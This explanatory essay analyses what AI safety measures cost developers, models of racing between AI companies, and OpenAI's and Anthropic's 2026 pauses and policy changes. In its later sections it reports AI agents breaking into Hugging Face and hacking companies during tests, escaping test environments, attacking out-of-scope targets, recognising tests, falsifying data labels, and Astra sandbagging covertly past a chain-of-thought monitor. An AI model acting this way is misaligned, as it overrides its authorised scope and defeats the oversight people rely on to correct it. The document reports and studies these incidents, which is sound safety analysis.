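If a company earns $4 billion a month and its revenue grows by 1% a month, the delay costs it $0.5 billion over the year. The cost rises to $3.2 billion at 5% monthly growth and $8.6 billion at 10%. By this calculation, a company with no growth would lose nothing, whatever its size.

These figures are probably too high, since some growth would come from new customers for the old models, but they could be too low if customers who left for a rival during the delay never came back. Past growth is also a poor guide to which row of the calculation applies. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, although he thinks it has likely picked up since.

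Enforcing rules against misuse also costs money. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, which would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the nine-month total. Only part of this is a cost of safety, because the rule-breakers probably include rival companies that train their own models on Claude's answers, and Anthropic might be better off without their business.

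When a model is delayed, the company's own researchers also have to work without it. According to figures in Mint, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Mowshowitz thinks the core of Anthropic's business plan is using models to build better models, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. On that view, each delay also postpones gains that would have helped with the next model.

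How much a delay for testing matters depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose the model would let researchers work 25% faster, but the company withholds it from them for four weeks while it runs tests. They do four weeks' worth of work instead of five, and need about six days at the faster pace to catch up. If the model would have doubled their speed, they need two weeks. Producing 45 times as much code surely doesn't make research 45 times as fast. OpenAI, which publishes similar figures, says that the amount of code is easy to measure but has an uncertain relationship to research progress, and that available computing power also limits the pace.

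Researchers lose that time only if the company keeps the model from its own staff. If employees can use the model while its release is delayed, the company loses sales but still gets the model's help with research. A company whose models speed up its research therefore loses more by testing before internal use than by testing before release, and the loss grows as the models get better at speeding up research.

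Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. This is one commentator's interpretation of a document written for investors, who may prefer not to hear about such costs.

### Which costs fall, and which grow?

Research has reduced the kinds of overhead that engineers can measure repeatedly. The first classifiers needed about 24 times as much additional computing as their successors, and the protected training of Llama cut the average tax by more than three-quarters. A team can try a filter that needs less computing, count how many attacks it stops and how many harmless requests it blocks, and try again the next day.

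The total bill may rise even so, because more capable models need protection in more places. It is the product of three things:

safeguard bill = added computing × share of use covered × cost of running the models

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest. Afterward, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. For Astra, it extended this to every use with tools. Suppose a company starts by monitoring 30% of its models' work at an added cost of 20%, or 6% of what it spends on running them. If it later halves the added cost but monitors everything, it pays 10%, and it will probably be running the models much more by then.

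The cost of expert review grows in a similar way and is harder to reduce. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its research staff. If each hour of that took six minutes to check, each researcher would spend about two and a half hours a day checking. At ten agent workdays per researcher workday, checking would take the full eight hours. Qualified reviewers also become scarcer as the work gets harder. There may be only a few dozen people who can judge a new method in virology, and they already have other work to do.

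People also watch agents to make sure the work gets done, so only part of that time is a cost of safety. In OpenAI's records for the last six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. As agents need less help, people will do less of this supervision, and a company that wants them to keep watching will have to pay them to do it for safety alone.

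OpenAI expects models to take over most security work soon, including defending against other models, and says this will let its safeguards keep up as models become more capable. That would replace scarce experts with computing power, which is much easier to buy. But the savings would depend on how far the company trusted one model to check another, since capable models tend to make similar mistakes.

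More computing power can't eliminate all of the delay, either. If a fault takes a week to appear, trying five fixes one after another takes more than a month, no matter how many copies of the model the developer runs in parallel.

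## Why might a developer skip a safety measure it believes in?

A developer that knows what a safety measure costs and is sure that it works may still decline to pay for it, because much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers, staff or shareholders.

Let C be the cost of the measure, d the amount by which it lowers the chance of a serious accident, H the harm such an accident would do, and s the share of that harm that the developer would bear. The developer gains by paying if

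d × s × H > C

and society as a whole gains if

d × H > C

A developer may skip a safety measure it knows would work if others would bear most of the harm from an accident. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $500 billion accident by one percentage point. It would reduce society's expected losses by $5 billion, but a developer that would bear 10% of the harm would save only $0.5 billion on average, so it skips the measure. The developer would pay for it if its share of the harm were above 20%.

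The share of the damage that a developer bears depends on the kind of accident. If a model deletes a customer's files, the developer may lose the customer, and so bears much of the damage. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so its share shrinks as accidents get worse. A company worth $50 billion bears at most 10% of the damage from a $500 billion accident and 5% from a $1 trillion accident.

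*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers, makes a similar distinction. It predicts that fierce competition will lead developers to spend considerably on safety for many types of accident, partly because a safer product is often a better one. But it argues that developers neglect research into unlikely catastrophes. Its evidence includes reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. These reports fit the argument, though a company might also rush a test because it doubts that the test is any good.

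### What is a demonstration worth?

That kind of doubt belongs in the calculation too. If q is the chance that a measure will still work on the next model, the developer gains by paying if

q × d × s × H > C

In the example above, society should pay for the measure if q is more than 20%. The developer that bears 10% of the harm shouldn't pay, from its own point of view, even if q is 100%, so showing it that the measure works would not change its decision.

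Demonstrating that a measure works matters more to a developer that bears, say, 30% of the harm. A working measure would save this developer $1.5 billion, so it will pay the $1 billion cost if q, the probability that the measure works, is above two-thirds. If q is 50%, the expected saving is only $0.75 billion and the developer skips the measure. Suppose a test could show before deployment whether the measure works. Half the time, the developer would learn that it does, buy it and come out $0.5 billion ahead, so the test is worth up to $250 million to the developer.

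A test of whether the measure works is worth twice as much to society as to the developer. Without a test, society would still do best to buy the measure, but it would waste $1 billion if the measure didn't work. The test would avoid that waste half the time, so it is worth $500 million to society. A developer will therefore tend to spend too little both on safety measures and on finding out whether they work.

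The test also has to reliably distinguish measures that work from those that don't. If all measures that work pass, but half of those that don't work also pass, a pass raises q from 50% to two-thirds, where this developer just breaks even. A test could easily be that weak if the model recognises tests and behaves well in them.

### How a race makes caution expensive

The discussion so far has assumed a developer with no competitors. When there are rivals, a precaution can also keep the developer from finishing first. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this.

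In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

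A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. By cutting its safety level slightly, a team gains a chance of overtaking a close rival but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. The teams keep cutting until these two effects balance, which gives

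chance of disaster = 1 − µ / (n × e)

or zero if µ is at least n × e. Armstrong and colleagues also solved two other versions, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which every team knows everybody's. With µ set to 2, which means that differences in capability can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everybody's |
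|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never lowers the chance of disaster in this model, and adding teams usually raises it. But adding teams can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take big risks in that version, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

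Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams would be better off not knowing each other's capabilities. When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader bases its precautions on the size of its lead. A leader with a large lead can be careful, but one that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Teams without this information can't react this way.

The model is highly simplified. Each team chooses once and can't respond to what the others do later, and only the winner can cause harm. The model shows how rivalry could lead every team to cut precautions they all believe in, but it contains no data on whether AI companies behave like this.

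### Are more rivals always worse?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. The economists assume that being first is enormously valuable and that an unsafe AGI could be catastrophic for everyone.

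As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed rather than safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once the number of firms passes a critical threshold, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

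This would help explain why the leaders of AI companies warn about a technology in which they invest billions. It would also give a firm a selfish reason to want regulation, since a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since spoken to current staff, says that people inside AI companies constantly discuss whether they should stop. Mills also reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI spending will exceed $7 trillion over the next five years. The leading developers will have to earn that money back by outpacing their competitors.

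One of the three economists had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make it more likely to win, but if any player goes past an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The danger therefore depends only on the most reckless player. The others have no reason to be more careful, since restraint would reduce their chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, and whether they can stay at a safe level depends on the player who most wants to win.

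A single developer would be more careful than two, but Polborn finds that further rivals can reduce the recklessness. With two players, a slight loosening of restrictions can easily decide who wins. With ten, it matters less. His measure of the pressure to loosen them is proportional to

(N − 1) × π / (N × (N + π))

where N is the number of players and π is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe. By this formula, two rivals feel more pressure than three only if π is less than 1. If they want to win more than they fear the catastrophe, a third rival makes things worse, as it does in the 2026 study.

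The number of competitors is therefore not enough for a government to decide whether to let two AI companies merge. The government would also need to know how the companies weigh winning against avoiding disaster, and whether the danger comes from all of them or only the most reckless.

### Would more expensive computing make developers more careful?

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examined a policy that sounds simpler, which is to change the price of computing power. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

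performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α / performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly extra computing improves results. Safety means the odds against causing a disaster, so a safety of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 10% chance of disaster. The exponent θ, the safety tax, in effect measures how much safety measures weaken as models improve. When θ is high, a better-performing model takes much more work to make safe. θ can also be low or even negative, for example if nobody will buy a self-driving car that isn't safe.

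Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a 10% chance of disaster doubles its computing for both purposes. If θ is 2, the odds against disaster fall from 9 to about 6.4, so the chance of disaster rises to 13.6%. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to about 10.7 and the chance falls to 8.5%. Raising the price of computing leads identical competitors to buy less of it, which makes them safer if θ is above α/β (1 in this case) and more dangerous if θ is below it.

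Jensen and colleagues also asked what happens if a government or chip supplier gives just one developer a discount. A large enough discount can make the chance of disaster as small as one likes, because no rival can keep up and the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. A smaller discount can increase that chance if it goes to a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its competitor. The competitor may cut back on safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that.

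They solved the model by computer for many chosen values, mostly for cases with two developers, so the results are not mathematical proofs. The safest policy also depends on θ, which nobody has measured for leading models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that the effect of giving each firm more resources depends on how many firms are competing. It can make the outcome safer when there are few firms, but makes it more dangerous when there are more than their model's critical number.

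### When would rivals hold back?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a very large danger may not stop a race. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units for a firm and has a 20% chance of happening whatever the firm does, because its rivals are going ahead. Staying out then has an expected value of −20. If racing adds 10 units for the chance of winning, its expected value is −10, so the firm races. Making the catastrophe ten times as bad lowers both figures by 180 and leaves the decision unchanged.

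This reasoning assumes that the firm has no effect on the danger. If holding back cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, it would be worth −5, which is better than racing. A worse catastrophe would then strengthen the case for holding back. With only a few leading developers, one of them slowing down would probably affect the danger at least a little.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm's restraint does make a difference. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to top speed, while safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. There is no danger until the leading firm's capability exceeds that knowledge. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They care only about money, and no government intervenes.

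If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can limit their pace to that of safety knowledge. In between, either racing or restraint can persist, so two equally dangerous industries could behave in opposite ways depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety progress and more patience about future profits make restraint easier to sustain. But a race remains possible even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can.

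As a simple example, suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced, but by only 10% if they kept pace with safety knowledge, which advances at half their top speed. If racing brings a constant yearly risk of disaster, both firms are better off holding back once that risk is above roughly 10%. Even then, each may be tempted to pull ahead while the other holds back.

Secrecy makes that temptation stronger. If a rival can see a firm's new capabilities only after a delay, the firm can build a longer lead before the rival responds. Here information about rivals' capabilities makes the industry safer, whereas in *Racing to the precipice* it made things worse. The two results are compatible because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't punish or reward each other, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. Jensen and colleagues also cite earlier work by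 Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, which found that revealing capabilities usually reduces the danger, except in a fierce rivalry where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. AI companies make repeated decisions and watch one another closely, so models in which firms can respond to each other seem more realistic.

### How much is due to the race?

A firm may skip a safety measure because others bear the harm or because adopting it would make the firm lose the lead. Gan (2026) tries to separate these reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The safety measure in his model is slower development. Three developers choose how much computing power to put into making AI models more capable, from when AI can automate the programming side of AI research until it outdoes human scientists in every field.

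If the developers race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to serve their joint interest would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

In Gan's model, a developer loses 0.25% of what it stands to gain for each month it waits. Each of the three developers counts only a third of the danger it adds, so without a prize for being first, it would accept a month's delay if that lowered the total hazard by at least 0.75 points. (A point of hazard is roughly a percentage point of risk when the risk is small.) At the speed developers choose when racing, one more month would lower the hazard by 8.3 points, so a developer that ignored the contest would slow down. Gan attributes the rest of the hurry to the prize.

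Removing the contest but leaving the externality closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the externality is removed first, and for an average of 65% across the two orders.

The contest looks so important partly because of Gan's assumptions. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research, and then set the strength of the contest to produce that choice. In his own checks, he found that no strength fits these assumptions if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because the externality and ordinary impatience would then make developers go at least as fast as he assumed even without a contest. How much of the hurry is due to the race therefore depends on how dangerous the developers think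 their work is.

Gan also finds that if one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way. In the model, requiring every developer to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, would cut the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, because they would still be racing. Publishing all research immediately would reduce the risk far more, because nobody could get ahead and each developer would bear all the danger its research added. But real companies publish late and keep much of their work private, and published research would also reach foreign rivals.

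### Can good practice spread?

Other researchers think these models make cooperation look harder than it has to be. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield agree that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety, but look for ways to change the incentives. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), lists four ways: communicating risks and benefits, working together on technical problems, being more open, and giving companies reasons to adopt standards.

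A small change in payoffs can determine whether a firm does better by always skipping a safety measure or by copying its rival. Imagine two firms that each make $3 billion if both pay for the measure and $1 billion if neither does. A firm that pays alone makes nothing, and one that skips alone makes $4 billion. Each firm then makes more by skipping, regardless of what the other does. Now suppose firms that pay also share their safety research, and missing out on it reduces the profit from skipping alone to $2 billion. Each firm now does best by copying the other. It should pay if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to pay, so proof that the other is paying can be enough to get both to pay.

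Customers and recruits may also reward a careful company. In the first example, the $1 billion measure cost the developer $0.5 billion more than it stood to gain. If the developer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, another $1 billion in sales from customers who value safety would close the gap. But those customers have to know about the measure. Anyone can test whether a filter refuses a dangerous request, but customers can't see a monitor that watches models inside the company.

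Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that such rewards can start a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure leads others to adopt it. In an essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

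Mowshowitz likes the recruiting idea but objects to the strategy. To set an example from the front, Anthropic has to help push AI forward, which encourages its rivals to speed up as well as to copy its safety practices. That would be worthwhile only if the practices were good enough, and he considers even Anthropic's "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company could set the same example from second place. Some recruits may also praise a practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters.

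Amodei has a stake in the answer, and a company can be interested in a practice without paying for it. His example is most convincing for practices that are cheap and easy to see. The objection about speed is harder to answer, because Anthropic could push its rivals both to make their models safer and to release them faster. If its example led every rival to halve the danger of each new model, but its competition led them to release new models twice as often, the danger per year would stay the same. Amodei also supports legislation, and writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

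Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer him some theoretical support. In their model, if one firm convincingly commits to going more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors slow down too. But the commitment has to be hard to abandon, and developers have weakened some of theirs.

### What would tell these explanations apart?

A company that skips a measure rarely says why, but the explanations predict different reactions to the same events.

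| Main reason for skipping the measure | Someone proves that it works | A rival catches up | A rival adopts it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt that it works | The company starts paying | Little change | Little change, unless the rival's results are convincing |
| Others bear the harm | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Fear of losing the lead | Little change | The company cuts back further | The company follows part of the way |
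| Unwillingness to be the only one paying | Little change | Little change | The company follows and keeps paying |

Several of these reasons may operate at once, so useful evidence would show which is strongest. Researchers could check whether a company tested a model for less time than it had planned after a rival's release. To check for a race to the top, they would need cases in which one company adopted an expensive measure and others copied it without being legally required to. The measure has to be expensive because companies might copy a cheap one for publicity under any of these explanations.

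Chan and colleagues propose several figures that would help, including how a company divides its computing power and how its researchers spend their time. Outsiders can estimate some of this from public sources, but companies regard much of it as commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report it to governments in confidence, possibly for publication only as industry-wide totals. Totals would show whether the industry was spending more on safety, but researchers would need each company's figures to see whether one cut its safety spending when another caught up.

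Even data on companies' safety spending would need careful interpretation. A company may spend less on a measure because its new model needs less of it, and an alarming incident may lead every company to spend more in the same month without any of them copying the others.

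## What have developers done when safety was costly?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their safety policies so that their commitments depend partly on what their rivals do. In 2026, both also delayed work that was worth a great deal to them, citing safety.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the dangerous abilities that the company tracks, such as skill with biological and chemical hazards. A model that reaches the "High" or "Critical" level in any of them needs stronger safeguards. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it added that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*).

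OpenAI attached four conditions to the clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, paraphrases the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well". This leaves out all four conditions, though OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

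OpenAI presents the clause as a response to changes in the industry. That reasoning is sound for some safeguards, such as filters against misuse. Suppose a filter stops 90 of 100 criminals from planning an attack with OpenAI's model. If an equally capable rival has no filter, most of the 90 can switch to the rival's model, and OpenAI's filter prevents few attacks. The reasoning fails for models that cause harm without being asked to. If one company's unmonitored agents have a 5% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, a second such company raises the total chance to almost 10%. A careless rival therefore doesn't weaken the case for a company to monitor its own agents.

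Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had previously committed to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to handle them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), but the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that commitment. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

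If Anthropic has such a lead, it must still wait. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes an appendix that requires the company to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or has used up its lead.

Dario Amodei wrote that halting AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable" in an essay of 30 November 2026, quoted in an Associated Press report published by WPXI. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

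*Racing to the precipice* models an AI race in which a team that can see its rivals takes precautions in proportion to its lead. Anthropic has adopted roughly this behaviour as policy. If it were two months ahead and needed three months to fix a dangerous fault, it could pause for two months and then continue with the fault unfixed. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the policy would seldom require a long delay. Anthropic also has to estimate its lead over companies that keep their newest models private.

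### Safeguards left switched off

At a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026, Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI told reporters that AI companies often run their most powerful models internally without important safeguards (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*, Fortune). Chan said these models may not have gone through much safety testing and that missing safeguards may have contributed to some recent incidents, which he did not name. He and Manning had not audited the companies, so their statement does not establish how common the practice is.

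According to Gioino, OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

Testers turn off filters to see what a model can do, but they don't have the same reason to turn off a monitor that only observes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later test of Astra in which the company ran its safeguards in "observation-only mode" to detect problems without interfering with the measurement. A monitor in this mode wouldn't block an attack itself, but it could alert someone who would stop it.

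OpenAI also reports that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, based on tests it ran afterwards. Only OpenAI has made that assessment, but if it is right, the company had effective safeguards and did not use them in this test. The reason it didn't is less clear. OpenAI was then monitoring mainly the work it considered riskiest, so it probably underestimated the danger of this test, though the cost of monitoring everything may also have influenced which work it chose to monitor.

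Companies can also spend less time on testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The revised framework relies partly on automated tests, supplemented by deeper reviews. Automation could make a shorter review just as thorough for questions a machine can grade, but it won't reveal a fault that takes weeks of use to appear.

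### What the companies held up

| When | What the company held up | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first Claude | Anthropic: the release, for about six months | Doubts about a new technology |
| Announced 18 August 2026 | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking |
| Until 28 August 2026 | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same two events |
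| September 2026 | OpenAI: training of its most advanced models | Another escape from a test environment |
| October 2026 | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failures in internal tests |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic: pre-training of its next model, for at least six weeks | No specific incident, according to Amodei |

In the earliest case, according to Amodei's own account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Anthropic held back its first Claude because it wasn't sure how safe such a new technology was.

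OpenAI's August pause shows a written commitment taking effect. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a goal. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level. The pause was the first time the company had paused any part of its development over safety.

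It is hard to tell how much of this OpenAI would have done without the Hugging Face breach. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in its announcement the same day, OpenAI named the breach and the evidence about Astra as the two developments behind the slowdown. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Its chip counts, described earlier, suggest that most of the computing power freed by the restrictions on Astra went to other models.

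By late September, OpenAI had disclosed another escape and paused training a second time. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. Giving up a release probably costs more than a short training pause, because the company has already paid to build the model.

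OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. According to 9to5Mac, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. A training pause delays future products but leaves existing ones on sale, and OpenAI kept releasing products too. It added the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same day as Opus 5.5. On 29 September, days after pausing training for the second time, it published safety information for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

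The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI had talked with companies including Anthropic and Google about pausing development. Each company would have lost less ground in a shared pause than by pausing alone.

Incidents prompted OpenAI's pauses, but Anthropic says that none prompted its delay in November. Amodei said that the company had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its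 own systems, and would check how a significant new training technique affected safety and monitorability before using it.

News reports differ on how much Anthropic stopped. Scripps News says the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, while the Associated Press mentions only the delay to pre-training. Scripps News also says Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

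Six weeks is a substantial part of a lead of a few months, but losing that time would cancel only part of the gain from Anthropic's recent speedup. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double speed, 46 weeks of work would produce about 77% more progress than 52 weeks at the old speed. Anthropic should also lose less than six weeks' progress, because it can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

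Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before staff may use it for research into making future models more capable. During the wait, they may use it for safety and security once the company has cleared it for internal use. By the earlier calculation, Anthropic loses a week of work at the faster pace if the new model would double the speed of research, and less if it would help less. The wait gives staff two weeks to watch the model at work before it helps to build its successor. With Mythos Preview, the most worrying behaviour appeared only after a 24-hour review, so the longer period should catch more, although some faults may take more than two weeks to show.

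### Why did OpenAI release Astra?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September even though some of the outside tests were inconclusive. Apollo Research had three days with a nearly final version and could read its chain of thought on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote about being tested in 50.6% of samples. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

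Rodriguez tells listeners that the testers couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. Apollo's statement was narrower, covering only what its own tests could show. Apollo had said much the same about Claude Opus 4.6, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, and Anthropic released that model too.

The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It was unable to finish testing this with Astra working as an agent, and made no claim about how well monitors work on the model overall. It also couldn't explain why Astra attacked outside targets in its simulated network. Astra often considered that the network might be simulated, and if it attacked only when it correctly believed this, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. The institute was still investigating when OpenAI published these findings.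 In the institute's early results, Astra's out-of-scope behaviour fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

In one of OpenAI's own tests, researchers also told Astra to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading Astra's chain of thought caught less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. This weakens any safety argument that depends on what Astra failed to do in a test, although it doesn't show that Astra would sandbag without being told to.

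OpenAI restricted what customers could do with Astra. It first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of a security flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected these limits to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately intended.

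These restrictions mainly address people who would misuse Astra. To guard against misbehaviour by Astra itself, OpenAI relied on training and a monitor that can pause or end a conversation. The monitor runs while Astra works and doesn't approve each action in advance, so harm can occur before it responds. For some requests from other companies' software, it can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the work.

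OpenAI went ahead because it judged that these protections sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, the standard in its framework. An internal safety group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided. They gave most weight to tests in which Astra respected restrictions far more often than Sol did. OpenAI also argued that a model this skilled could help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers used them.

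Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called the release irresponsible because OpenAI knew that its best evidence for Astra's good behaviour was questionable. It quoted two OpenAI employees, Tomek Korbak, who was "deeply worried" by the decline in monitorability, and Marcus Williams, who feared that Astra was sabotaging safety work it disliked. The UK AI Security Institute had found no unprompted sabotage of safety research in its own tests, but Astra might have recognised those tests too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the sudden drop of several bad behaviours to almost zero looked like the result of fixing specific problems rather than their causes.

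The two sides partly disagree about what a developer has to prove. Under one standard, it may release a model unless tests reveal a serious danger, so inconclusive results don't prevent release. Under the other, it has to show first that the danger is low. Apollo's conclusion then leaves a gap in the evidence, which OpenAI can't easily fill with other tests because Astra may recognise those too. OpenAI's framework is closer to the second standard, but the company judges its own evidence.

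At the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised that the company would hold back further scaling if monitorability fell too far. Transformer also objected that OpenAI hadn't said how far that was. Until OpenAI names a limit, outsiders can't tell whether a future model has crossed it.

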